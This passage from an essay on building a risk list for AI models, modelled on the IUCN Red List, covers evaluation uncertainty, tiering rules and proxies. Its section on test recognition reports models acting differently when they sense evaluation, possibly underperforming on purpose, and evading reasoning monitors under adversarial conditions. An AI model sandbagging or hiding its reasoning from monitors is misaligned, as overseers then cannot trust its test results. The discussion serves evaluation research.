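The clearest sign of **weak elicitation** is a score that jumps when the tools or settings change, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics score did when testers turned reasoning on. Running the same test more times will not help. IUCN similarly notes that when estimation methods are weak, collecting more data does not necessarily reduce the error. A thousand runs in a plain chat window precisely measure the model's performance only in that setting. Testers need to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until extra effort stops raising the score or they have used up the list's standard budget.

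A faulty test can produce the same low score. In July 2026 AISI described a cyber evaluation that an accidental misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. An assessor should ask whether anyone has ever solved the task in the form the model received.

**Some tests are too easy.** A test can no longer distinguish between strong models when they all get close to full marks. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup in one of Anthropic's tests, using an experimental set of supporting software. The threshold for the task was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The company said it was in a "gray zone" where it could no longer straightforwardly rule out the capability, and it expected the problem to get worse with later models. It therefore came to rely on the staff survey.

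The solution is to build harder tests, but this is slow, and models may outgrow those too. Passing an easy test is still evidence against the low tier, though it leaves the higher ones open. An assessor who has only such results should usually choose between intermediate and high, because data deficient would be too generous.

Sometimes the evidence exists but is withheld from the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

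Publishing the redacted material might not have settled everything, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For a list that grades capability, the doubt about the threshold matters more than the agreement about risk.

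The Red List has a precedent for confidential evidence. When assessors have a valid reason to keep the specimen details of an undescribed species out of the public listing, IUCN still requires them to submit the details and keeps them confidential. An AI list could work the same way, with an independent assessor who sees the results and publishes the tier, the grade of the evidence and a description of what is missing. If the developer will not show the results even to that assessor, the domain should stay "not evaluated". Otherwise a company could hide alarming results and be labelled "data deficient".

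### Models that recognise tests or hold back

The remaining cause is the hardest to fix. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, or it may perform below its ability. For loss of control, testers want to know how a model chooses to behave, so good behaviour in a test it has recognised is weak evidence. For cyber or biology, they want to know what the model can do, so a success is still evidence that it has the capability, but a failure may not show that it lacks it.

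Apollo Research has run into the first problem at least twice. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Apollo could not produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being evaluated, and objects that Anthropic's system card treated this as a procedural footnote. In September 2026, the AI publication Transformer reported that Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Mentions of being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

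These are good examples of what "data deficient" ought to mean, at least for loss of control. A competent tester had access to the model, tried to assess it and explained why the results could not support a verdict. A list would include this outcome in the model's entry, where it would be harder to overlook than in a long system card.

Underperformance can be harder to spot, because a low score looks the same whether or not the model was trying. Testers could look for it by giving a model the same tasks under different descriptions, such as presenting a set of hacking tasks as a safety evaluation in one run and as routine work for a security company in another. A large difference between the scores would be a reason to distrust the lower one. Similar scores would be weaker evidence that the model was trying, since it might recognise both versions as tests.

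Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes while it works. Charnock and colleagues recommend this to distinguish refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits, but the method is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when someone asks them to.

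OpenAI likewise found that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, so an assessor should no longer treat clean-looking reasoning as proof that a model was doing its best. That finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to try, and Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, so the evidence doesn't show that Astra routinely hides what it can do.

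This affects how far readers can rely on a finding of low risk. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

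A "low" of this kind holds only while the model's capabilities remain limited. It also assumes that testers have measured those limits correctly, which would be false if a model had underperformed without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more prevalent, than the company believes. If an AI list used such a judgement, the entry should state that it depends on limited capability, so that assessors know to reopen it when a more capable version appears.

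### Tags that give the cause

IUCN has two tags that assessors can attach to a Data Deficient species. "Unknown provenance" applies when the only specimens have no usable information about where they came from, as with the Bogotá hummingbird. Assessors use the other tag when taxonomic uncertainty explains the lack of information, because the few known specimens may well be hybrids, odd individuals or rare colour forms of another species. Most Data Deficient species need neither tag.

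On an AI list, nearly every data deficient entry should have a tag stating the cause, because the causes vary widely and determine who could fix the problem.

| Tag | Who could resolve it |
|---|---|
| Limited access | The developer |
| Weak elicitation | The testers, with the developer's help if the model needs further training |
| Test too easy | The organisations that build and fund tests |
| Results withheld | The developer, or a regulator with the power to publish |
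| Test recognition or underperformance | Nobody reliably yet, so it is a research problem |
| Identity uncertain | The developer |

The "identity uncertain" tag corresponds to the Red List's own tags. It would cover models that appear online with no known developer, and test reports that name a product but not the version of its weights. The "results withheld" tag would apply only when the independent assessor has seen enough to confirm that someone ran proper tests.

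An entry could have several tags. Counting the tags across all entries would also be useful. If most data deficient entries had that status because their tests were too easy, funders would know to pay for harder tests, and pressing developers for more access would do little good.

### How freely to use the label

Conservationists disagree about how readily an assessor should use Data Deficient. IUCN discourages "liberal use" because assessors can often classify a poorly known species from changes in its habitat or other causes of decline. When the data cover only part of a species' range, IUCN advises assessors to try plausible assumptions about the rest before using the label.

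Mike Hoffmann, a senior scientist at IUCN's Species Survival Commission, told Undark that the Data Deficient category had tended to be "a bit of a dumping ground". Assessors could choose it to avoid understating the danger with Least Concern or seeming to exaggerate it with Vulnerable. The share of species in the category rose at first but has fallen over the past decade. Akçakaya and colleagues attribute the fall to better data and guidance.

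Some herpetologists think IUCN has gone too far. In *Species complexes and the importance of Data Deficient classification*, Scherz, Glaw and colleagues (2019) make their case with a frog from Madagascar, *Mantidactylus lugubris*. The name covered a complex, a group of similar species that biologists had not yet properly separated. An earlier assessment, which some of the same researchers had worked on, followed the guidelines and treated nearly the whole complex as one species. The combined range covered most of eastern Madagascar, and the frog was classified as Least Concern.

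The researchers then described two of the hidden species and judged both to be Endangered. With those two split off, *M. lugubris* had a known range of about 7,000 square kilometres and would qualify as Vulnerable. So the Least Concern listing had been wrong for all three. The researchers estimate that between a fifth and a third of Madagascar's roughly 360 recognised frog species belong to species complexes.

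Scherz and colleagues want assessors to use Data Deficient whenever it is unclear which species a name refers to, even if there are plenty of data on the species complex as a whole. They argue that a confident but poorly founded listing misleads officials into thinking the science is finished, which makes them less willing to fund fieldwork or grant permits for it. They admit that their proposal would increase the number of Data Deficient species, and that conservation planners tend to leave those out of their priorities.

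One product name can cover many versions of an AI model with different abilities, much as one species name can cover a complex of several species. Model versions are easier to separate, because the list's dated entries would already distinguish most of them, while biologists may need years of fieldwork and genetic analysis to separate two frog species. Scherz and colleagues also prefer defining a species narrowly to labeling it Data Deficient when biologists can do so with confidence.

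The dumping-ground problem could be worse for AI. An assessor who rates a commercial model's risk as high might face a legal challenge from the developer, which rarely happens when listing a frog as Vulnerable, so data deficient would be the more comfortable choice.

The mistake in the frog listing, however, was a reassuring label based on weak evidence. This suggests a compromise in which assessors use "data deficient" freely when the alternative is a poorly supported "assessed low", and sparingly when the alternative is intermediate or high.

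## Placing a model when the evidence is uncertain

This compromise needs a rule for how uncertain the evidence must be before an assessor stops trying to choose a tier. Under the Red List's fairly precise rule, assessors work out which categories are consistent with the evidence. They use Data Deficient only if those categories range from Least Concern to Critically Endangered, and otherwise they have to choose one.

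### From an uncertain number to a set of categories

IUCN asks assessors to give each uncertain quantity a best estimate and a range of plausible values. Suppose ornithologists think an island bird has 230 mature individuals, but the true number could be between 180 and 320. The range can be a 90% confidence interval if the estimate comes from a statistical method. It can also be one expert's opinion or the consensus of a group, as long as the assessors explain how they chose it.

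The assessors then compare the whole range of estimates with the criteria. The estimates for the bird fall on both sides of 250, criterion D's limit for Endangered, so Endangered and Vulnerable are both plausible. They repeat this for every criterion they have data for. The Red List shows only one category, but the supporting documents should list all the plausible ones.

A wide range of estimates can still establish a minimum category. If even the most optimistic analysis gives a 10% chance of extinction within 100 years, the species is at least Vulnerable.

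IUCN's advice on choosing a category depends on which ones remain plausible:

| Plausible categories | What IUCN recommends |
|---|---|
| Two or more threatened categories | The most serious of them |
| Least Concern and Vulnerable, equally plausible | Near Threatened |
| Least Concern, Vulnerable and Endangered, equally plausible | Near Threatened or Vulnerable |
| Everything from Least Concern to Critically Endangered | Data Deficient |

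This advice is not entirely consistent. Under IUCN's 2019 guidelines, assessors should first try to pick the most plausible category. If they can't identify one, they should decide by their attitude to risk or, failing that, take the middle category. Either approach makes Endangered the most plausible category for the bird, but they would give different categories if the best estimate were 280.

The wording for Data Deficient also varies. The 2019 guidelines allow the label when Least Concern and Critically Endangered are both plausible. One passage of the 2024 guidelines requires every category in between to be *equally* plausible, while another requires only that the upper and lower bounds span the full set of categories. The looser version suits AI better, because an assessor who does not know how much a model is holding back has little basis for saying that three tiers are equally plausible.

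### Dispute tolerance and risk tolerance

Two assessors can agree on all the data and still choose different categories. The official text of the criteria (IUCN, 2012) attributes this to two attitudes.

Dispute tolerance is how readily an assessor discards extreme values. If one expert out of five thinks the island bird is down to 40 individuals, an assessor with low dispute tolerance keeps that figure, which makes Critically Endangered plausible, while one with high dispute tolerance drops it. IUCN recommends a low value, usually 0.0, which keeps the whole range. IUCN accepts that assessors may sometimes want to exclude an extreme value that reflects someone's bias rather than real uncertainty in the data.

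Risk tolerance is how strong the evidence of danger must be before an uncertain species goes into a higher category. A "precautionary" assessor lists a species as threatened unless it is highly likely that it isn't, while an "evidentiary" assessor does so only on strong evidence. IUCN asks for a "precautionary but realistic" attitude and suggests a setting slightly below the midpoint, perhaps 0.40 to 0.49. It also advises against worst-case reasoning because this may make listings unrealistically precautionary.

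Assessors' attitude to uncertainty can matter a lot when monitoring data are scarce. *Overfishing and climate change elevate extinction risk of endemic sharks and rays* describes a reassessment of species in the southwest Indian Ocean whose previous assessment had taken an evidentiary attitude. This time the assessors considered each species' life history and whether known or suspected fishing overlapped with the depths and areas where it lives. A species could therefore qualify as threatened without a population count.

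IUCN wants one risk tolerance for the whole Red List, regardless of a species' economic importance or the cost of saving it. An AI list would need the same rule, because an assessor might otherwise demand stronger evidence against a model that earns its developer billions. The list's maintainers could perhaps justify a lower tolerance for biology than for cyber if they thought mistakes about biological weapons were worse, but they would have to apply it to every model.

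### The fuzzy-number method

*Making consistent IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (Akçakaya, Ferson and colleagues, 2000) proposed a way to calculate a species' plausible categories without changing the criteria. Assessors then had no specific guidelines for uncertain data, so those with different attitudes to uncertainty could classify the same species differently. IUCN's guidance has included the method since 2001.

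The method uses fuzzy numbers, which are ranges with a shape. The simplest shape is a triangle. For the island bird, the triangle rises from a height of 0 at 180 to 1 at the best estimate of 230, then falls to 0 at 320. If the best estimate is itself a range, the top is flat and the shape is a trapezoid.

Dispute tolerance sets the height at which the assessor cuts the triangle, and the assessor keeps only the values where the triangle reaches that height. At a tolerance of 0, the range is the full 180 to 320. At 0.5 it shrinks to 205 to 275, and at 1 only the best estimate is left.

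The software then gives the statement "fewer than 250 mature individuals" a degree of truth, rather than marking it true or false, and carries this through the rest of the criteria. Finally, it uses risk tolerance to reduce the result to one category. *Using fuzzy intervals to represent measurement error*, an account of the same approach, points out that this last step isn't required and may be counterproductive. RAMAS, a commercial program for Red List assessments, often reports a single category together with the range of plausible ones. An AI list should probably report both, with the single tier for the public and the full range for anyone who has to act on it.

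The height of the triangle is not a probability, so an assessor only needs to know which values are plausible and which is best, not how likely each one is. Some researchers have suggested using Bayesian methods, which work with probabilities, instead. *IUCN classifications under uncertainty* (2012) says these may have merit but would need an explicit and objective way to assign likelihoods from uncertain data. That would be hard to find for AI, because nobody can say with much confidence that a model has, for example, a 15% chance of improving by 40 points with better tools. The drawback of not using probabilities is that a risk tolerance of 0.45 can't be read as "act if the chance of danger exceeds 45%".

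In practice, many assessors are less careful than the method allows. According to *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* (2020), almost no species has the data for a proper confidence interval, and some assessors would rather not think about uncertainty at all. The module in IUCN's database that implements the method was still optional then.

### Four hypothetical models

AI assessors have one advantage, because they can usually calculate an interval. Suppose the cyber domain of an AI list relied on one test of 50 hacking tasks. A model belongs in the low tier if it can solve under 20% of such tasks, the intermediate tier if it can solve 20% to 50%, and the high tier if it can solve more than 50%.

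A score on 50 tasks is only an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. The assessor could put a 90% Wilson interval around it, a standard range for success rates that works fairly well for small samples. If *p* is the share solved, *n* the number of tasks and *z* is 1.645, then:

- the centre of the interval is (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)
- the distance from the centre to either end is *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

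For a model that solves 5 of the 50 tasks, the interval is centred on 12.1% and extends 7.1 points to each side, from 5.0% to 19.2%.

The interval covers only sampling error. The assessor also has to judge how much higher the model might score with better elicitation, and extend the plausible range to match.

| Model | Tasks solved | 90% interval | Plausible score with better elicitation | Plausible range | Placement |
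|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 50 | 5–19% | No real gain expected | 5–19% | Assessed low |
| B | 5 of 50 | 5–19% | Up to 55% | 5–55% | Data deficient |
| C | 15 of 50 | 21–41% | Up to 60% | 21–60% | Assessed high |
| D | Not tested | None | Unknown | None | Not evaluated |

Models A and B have the same score. Model A's testers kept improving the tools and prompts until the score stopped rising, and its whole range lies in the low tier. Model B's testers used a plain chat window, and similar models improved a lot once they could run code. Its range covers all three tiers, so the assessor can't place it.

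Model C almost certainly belongs in the intermediate or high tier. The list should follow IUCN's advice for threatened species and place it in the higher one. The entry could read "assessed high (plausible range: intermediate to high)", so that readers can distinguish Model C from a model that has clearly passed the 50% line.

Before applying the rule, the assessor must check whether anyone has run the test. Model D has no score, so any result from 0% to 100% is possible, and an assessor who applied the rule mechanically would wrongly call the model data deficient. Earlier versions of the RAMAS software could make the same mistake because they treated most blank fields as "unknown", and the company strongly recommends not leaving any blank.

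These placements depend quite heavily on using a 90% interval. Scientists more often use 95%, which would widen Model A's interval to 4–21%. Low and intermediate would then both be plausible, and Model A would go into the intermediate tier. Model C's interval would become 19–60%, which covers all three tiers, so it would be data deficient. The list would have to set the interval in advance, because otherwise assessors could choose whichever gave the answer they wanted.

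The rule is also awkward because a small drop in score can move a model from the top tier to data deficient, which has no tier. If Model C had solved 14 tasks instead of 15, its 90% interval would have started at 19%, and it would have been data deficient instead of high. Unless data deficient models face rules about as strict as those for high models, developers would again gain from uncertainty.

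### How risk tolerance changes the answer for B and C

IUCN leaves the exact calculation to software, but a simplified version shows how risk tolerance affects the result. At a risk tolerance of 0, the assessor uses the top of the plausible range. At 0.5, the assessor uses the best estimate, and at 1, the bottom of the range. For tolerances in between, the assessor interpolates linearly. Each model's best estimate is its actual score, which is 10% for Model B and 30% for Model C. The table shows which tier each model would be in if the assessor had to choose one.

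| Risk tolerance | Score used for B | Tier for B | Score used for C | Tier for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | High | 60% | High |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | Intermediate | 45% | Intermediate |
| 0.40 | 19% | Low | 36% | Intermediate |
| 0.49 | 11% | Low | 31% | Intermediate |
| 1 | 5% | Low | 21% | Intermediate |

Model B could go into any tier, depending only on the assessor's attitude. This is a good argument for a data deficient label, because any tier would reflect the assessor more than the model. IUCN's suggested settings would also put Model B in the low tier, the one result a precautionary list should avoid. So the assessor needs to check first whether the evidence allows every tier, and apply risk tolerance only to models where it doesn't.

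Model C rates high only at tolerances below about 0.17. At IUCN's suggested settings it would rate intermediate, which contradicts the advice to choose the higher of two plausible categories. It would also rate intermediate under the 2019 instruction to choose the most plausible category.

In this case the higher tier seems right, mainly because the best estimate is too low. Weak elicitation only pushes scores down, so a raw score of 30% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. A setting just below the midpoint makes sense if the true value is about as likely to lie above the best estimate as below it. If the assessor expected ordinary improvements in testing to bring Model C to 50%, and used that as the best estimate, any setting below 0.5 would put it in the high tier. Raising Model B's best estimate to 20% would likewise move it from low to intermediate throughout IUCN's suggested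 range.

Choosing the higher tier can overstate a model's risk. In their 2026 review, Akçakaya and colleagues warn that changing the Red List criteria to catch every species at risk could also lead to many species with negligible risk being listed as threatened. An AI list that put every model like C in the high tier might have the same problem, and readers could stop taking the tier seriously. But a developer can respond to an unfair placement with thorough testing. If the tests show that Model C never gets past 45%, the top of its range falls and it moves to the intermediate tier. Choosing the lower tier would instead reward the developer for leaving the risk uncertain.

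Dispute tolerance matters just as much. If the assessor treats Model B's range as a triangle and cuts it at a height above about 0.11, the high tier is no longer plausible. Model B would then be intermediate instead of data deficient, even though the evidence had not changed. IUCN's recommended value of 0.0 is the safer choice for AI if the assessor has a good reason for the top of the range.

### Where the rule fits AI badly

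Red List categories are broad. *Improvements to the Red List Index* gives the example of a species whose range is estimated at 500 square kilometres. If it met the other conditions, the species would be Endangered even if its true range were as small as 100 square kilometres or as large as 4,999. Under criterion D, a population estimate would have to be uncertain by a factor of more than 20 to include both numbers low enough for Critically Endangered and numbers too high for any threatened category.

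In the hypothetical test, the intermediate tier spans only 30 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics score rose by at least that much when it used reasoning. If hacking scores are as sensitive to the test setup, a large share of low-scoring models could be classified as data deficient.

Adding more tiers in the middle would not help, because a model is data deficient whenever its range reaches both the lowest tier and the highest. The outer thresholds would have to be further apart. With thresholds at 10% and 80%, Model B would be intermediate, because its range would cover only the low and intermediate tiers. But Model A would also be intermediate, because its interval reaches 19%. To count as low, a model could solve at most one of the 50 tasks.

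Adding tasks reduces only some of the uncertainty. A longer test would solve Model A's problem but do little for Model B. If Model B solved 50 tasks out of 500, its interval would shrink from 5–19% to about 8–12%, but the top of its plausible range would stay at 55%.

The Red List has a similar problem with species that are hard to find. Suppose entomologists have recorded a beetle in two map squares with a total area of 8 square kilometres, but there are 3,000 square kilometres of suitable forest. The beetle could occupy any area between those two figures. IUCN tells assessors to estimate how much of the forest it occupies instead of assuming either extreme. They should base the estimate on how hard people have searched and on what else might limit the beetle, such as predators or disease. If the plausible areas would still place it anywhere from Critically Endangered to Least Concern, the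 beetle is Data Deficient unless another criterion applies.

Someone assessing an AI model could treat its score like the records of a species, as the bottom of the range, and estimate the top from how hard the testers tried. The best evidence for the top would be how much similar models gained on the same tasks when testers gave them better tools. Proxies such as training compute might narrow the range further. A second test in the same domain could serve as another criterion. If experts watched Model B break into a well-defended network, for example, the assessor could place it in the high tier whatever its score on the 50 tasks.

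Without a requirement for such evidence, the rule would be easy to abuse in either direction. A cautious assessor can always imagine better tools, and so could classify every model rated low as data deficient, which is the worst-case reasoning that IUCN discourages. A developer could claim that its testers had tried everything, and so have a Model B treated as a Model A.

**A poor test can make the range look narrow.** Suppose a model solves none of the 50 tasks. Its 90% interval runs from 0% to 5%, about a third as wide as Model A's. The model might be harmless, but it would get the same result if it refused every request or if the test's setup made every task unsolvable. In those last two cases, the interval would be narrow even though the test hadn't measured what the model can do.

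Passing an easy test rules out only the low tier, so a model can also be placed too high. For example, a model that solves 48 of 50 easy tasks has an interval of 89–99%, which could be mistaken for firm evidence that it belongs in the high tier.

Human judgment may not correct this. *Uncertainty in classifying endangered species* reports that assessors using a related IUCN method, which estimates whether a species is already extinct, seemed to set narrower bounds than was prudent, though this was hard to confirm. Assessors of AI models who are given a calculated interval could be even more tempted to accept it as it is.

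An AI list should therefore not accept a statistical interval on its own as the plausible range. To place a model in the low tier, the assessor should have to show that the tasks were solvable, that refusals did not cause the failures and that further elicitation had stopped raising the score. If the assessor can't show all three, the range should have no upper limit, and a model that scored zero would be data deficient.

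## Estimating the risk of entries without enough data

When the evidence is consistent with every tier, an assessor cannot place a model in one, but may still be able to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous. Conservationists have made such estimates for thousands of Data Deficient species, and assessors have since classified enough of those species to check how accurate the estimates were.

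### Predictions for Data Deficient species

In *More than half of data deficient species predicted to be threatened*, Borgelt, Dorber and colleagues (2022) used 28,363 species that already had a risk category to train and test a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into groups. Its inputs included each species' taxonomic class, the size of its range and the human pressures within that range. On the quarter of the species held back for testing, the classifier correctly predicted whether a species was threatened about 85% of the time.

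They then applied it to 7,699 Data Deficient species. It classed 56% of them as threatened, compared with 28% of the species that had enough data. Among Data Deficient amphibians, it classed 85% as threatened (960 of 1,130).

The classifier was 85% accurate overall but less reliable when it called a species threatened. In testing, those predictions were right only 60% of the time for marine species and 67% for the rest, compared with at least 92% when it called a species safe. If it made mistakes at the same rates on the Data Deficient species, only about two in five of those species would really be threatened.

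In *Automated assessment reveals that the extinction risk of reptiles is widely underestimated*, Caetano, Chapple and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller difference. Their classifier predicted that 29% of Data Deficient reptiles and 26% of unevaluated ones were threatened, compared with 21% of assessed reptiles.

Borgelt and colleagues also predicted that 59% of Data Deficient reptiles were threatened, so the high figure for amphibians does not explain the disagreement. Their study included marine reptiles, while the other covered only land and freshwater species. The two teams also used different range maps and trained their classifiers on different animals.

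The classifiers also had different error rates. The one trained on many groups correctly identified 80% of the threatened non-marine species in its test and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. The reptile classifier identified 70% and wrongly flagged 5%, so it in effect required stronger evidence to classify a species as threatened. It is hard to say how much each of these differences matters, but one study's figure for reptiles is twice the other's.

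Both classifiers were trained on human assessments and could have picked up the assessors' habits. Caetano and colleagues found that in most regions the share of reptiles predicted to be threatened depended on who had assessed and reviewed the species. They also note that earlier automated predictions with high reported accuracy did much worse when compared with later human assessments.

### What reassessed species turned out to be

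A stronger test is to wait until assessors have enough information to place a Data Deficient species, and see where it goes.

| Group | Data Deficient species later given a category | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups (Borgelt and colleagues) | 123 | 50% threatened | 28% of species with enough data |
| Birds (*Improvements to the Red List Index*) | 38 | 84% threatened or Near Threatened | 12% of all birds, a figure that may leave out Near Threatened species |
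| Sharks, rays and chimaeras (Dulvy and colleagues) | 348 | 30% threatened | 37% of species with enough data |

The first row comes from a Red List update that IUCN released after Borgelt and colleagues had trained their classifier. The classifier predicted that 63 of the 123 species were threatened, and the true number was 62. This close match overstates its accuracy, because many of the errors cancelled out. It classified 94 species correctly, or 76%.

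The classifier's predictions that species were safe held up worst. Of the 60 species predicted to be safe, 14 turned out to be threatened, an error rate of 23%, compared with 7–8% in the original test. The sample is small, but it suggests that a classifier trained on well-known species is less reliable when it predicts that poorly known ones are safe. With the error rates from this update, about 53% of the 7,699 Data Deficient species would be threatened, close to the original prediction.

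*Harnessing the potential of integrated systematics for conservation* reports a similar pattern in the plant genus *Myrcia*. Most of the species that had too few records to be categorized in 2007 but enough by 2017 were classified as threatened or Near Threatened. These assessments were only preliminary and were based on the size of each species' range.

Sharks and their relatives are the exception. In *Overfishing drives over one-third of all sharks and rays*, Dulvy, Pacoureau and colleagues (2021) reassessed 454 species that had been Data Deficient in 2014, listing 106 as threatened, 202 as Least Concern and 106 as still Data Deficient. About 30% of the species that left the Data Deficient category were threatened, compared with over one-third of the whole group.

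The reassessment also tested two forecasts from 2014, and the simpler one was much more accurate. A statistical model based on the species' traits had predicted that 24% of all sharks, rays and chimaeras were threatened. IUCN's simple rule, which assumes that Data Deficient species are threatened as often as the others, gave 33%. The estimate in 2021 was 37.5%. For the Data Deficient species alone, the trait model implied that about 14% were threatened and IUCN's rule about 33%. Of those later placed in another category, 30% were threatened.

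Reassessed species are not a random sample of the Data Deficient ones. Cazalis and Santini expect the easiest species to resolve to be fairly common ones with large ranges, most of which will become Least Concern. In a Red List update they used to check their method, 73 of 180 reassessed species stayed Data Deficient. If the hardest species to resolve are also the rarest, reassessment results will make the remaining ones look safer than they are.

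### Why missing data can go with danger

Rarity can make a species both hard to study and more likely to go extinct. Biologists seldom come across a species with few individuals or a tiny range, so they collect little data on it. Howard, Flather and Stephens (2020), in *A global assessment of the drivers of threatened terrestrial species richness*, explain that specialist species with small ranges often also have small populations. A local catastrophe or human disturbance can then wipe them out.

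Before 2002, for example, ornithologists knew the long-legged thicketbird of Fiji from five specimens and a few unconfirmed sightings. Surveys after its rediscovery led to an estimate of 50 to 250 individuals, and IUCN listed it as Endangered.

But data can be missing for reasons that have little to do with rarity. In 2007, a tenth of Data Deficient bird species lived only in Somalia and neighbouring parts of Ethiopia, where poor security had kept ornithologists from learning anything about them for two decades. Hayward, Verdon-Kidd and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying hotspots of faunal data deficiency to direct urgent research and monitoring* that Data Deficient species cluster in tropical South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and that these clusters are not always in the places with the most species.

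Deep water may protect sharks and rays as well as leave them unstudied. Overfishing endangers every threatened shark and ray species, and deep water keeps animals away from both fishing boats and biologists. About 18% of deepwater species are Data Deficient, compared with 9% of coastal ones, but only 11% of deepwater species are threatened, compared with 51% of coastal ones. Dulvy and colleagues mention pocket sharks and a guitarfish, each known from a single specimen, that are listed as Least Concern because fisheries are unlikely to catch them.

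A species can also look rare because few people have looked for it. When assessors last considered the dragonfly *Elattoneura campioni* in 2010, the main public database had no records of it. It now has 29 records, which suggest the species is more widespread than biologists had thought. A classifier that relies on known ranges could easily overestimate the danger to a species whose range looks small only because few people have searched for it.

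Whether missing data mean higher risk depends on why the data are missing, and the same is true of AI models.

### How missing entries widen a headline figure

A list's headline figure also depends on what its authors assume about entries without enough data. Let *N* be the number of assessed species, *T* the number known to be threatened, *D* the number that are Data Deficient and *p* the share of those that are really threatened. The true threatened share is then:

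(*T* + *pD*) / *N*

Nobody knows *p*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. In the 2025 Red List, *N* was 172,620, *T* was 48,646 and *D* was about 22,748.

| Assumption about Data Deficient species | Threatened share of all assessed species |
|---|---|
| None are threatened | 28% |
| They are threatened as often as the others | 32% |
| 56% are threatened, as Borgelt and colleagues predicted for their sample | 36% |
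| All are threatened | 41% |

The commonly cited 28% is therefore the lowest possible figure. In *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues (2023) use the second row's assumption for their best estimate and the two extremes as bounds. They also leave extinct species out of the total, which would raise the table's figures very slightly. They expect Data Deficient amphibians to be threatened at least as often as other amphibians.

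The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals the Data Deficient share of the list, which is 13 percentage points here. The gap was far wider for sharks and their relatives in 2014, when nearly half of them were Data Deficient and the threatened share could have been anywhere from 17% to 64%. By 2021 the range had narrowed to between 33% and 46%.

Uncertainty about the total does not always affect other conclusions. Howard and colleagues studied why some regions have more threatened species than others, and got much the same results when they repeated their analysis under several assumptions about Data Deficient species.

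These percentages apply only to the assessed species, which are not a random sample of life on Earth. They come mostly from better-known groups, and the threatened share ranges widely between groups, from 6.5% for cone snails to 13% for birds, 41% for amphibians and 69% for cycads. If the formula also counted Not Evaluated species as unknown, the threatened share of the two million described species could be anywhere from about 2% to 95%.

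An AI list would have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it has 40 assessed models, with 6 rated high and 14 rated data deficient. The share that belongs in the high tier could be anything from 15% to 50%. If the data deficient models belong there at the same rate as the others, the share is 23%. A headline of "15% of models rated high" would be accurate but misleading, so the list should publish the whole range.

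### What proxies can show about a model

An assessor could estimate an AI model's risk from proxies, which are indirect indicators of its capability. Most are inexpensive, and some are available even if nobody has evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the upper level at 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The developer can calculate this before training begins, so a regulator could ask for the figure before there is a model to test.

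Compute measures an input to a model rather than its capabilities. Developers keep finding ways to use compute more efficiently, so models below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Further training can also change a model a great deal. An assessor who knew only the compute behind Qwen2.5 would have missed how much better QwQ-32b was at mathematics. Similarly, the reptile classifier rated a few Critically Endangered species as Least Concern, partly because its data did not directly cover local threats such as quarrying and fires.

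**The Epoch Capabilities Index**, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, measures results instead. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November. A model that scored 160 but hadn't been tested on hacking or biology would be roughly a year behind, and an assessor could look up how earlier models with similar scores did on those tests.

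This only works if general capability predicts dangerous capability well, and the relationship could differ between domains. The Chinese traffic-light scheme's evaluators cleared every model for cyber but not for biology, so the same index score might be reassuring in one domain but not the other. The index also requires at least four benchmark scores, which probably excludes many of the models that most need an estimate.

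Following the species studies, researchers could measure how well the index predicts danger by hiding the tiers of already assessed models, predicting those tiers from the index and counting the mistakes. They should leave out all of one developer's models at a time, much as Cazalis and Santini left out a whole taxonomic family when testing their method. Otherwise the predictor could score well just by recognising close relatives. The main obstacle is the shortage of examples. Borgelt and colleagues had more than 28,000 species with known categories, and nowhere near that many AI models have been thoroughly tested.

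**Results for related models** are probably the best of these proxies when they exist, because they come from dangerous-capability tests. If a parent model can already help with a biological weapon, an assessor should presume that a version with further training can too, unless tests show otherwise. It is much less safe to presume that the version lacks an ability because its parent does, as QwQ-32b shows, since the further training may have added it. Even when a larger sibling lacks an ability, a smaller model may have it if the two were trained differently.

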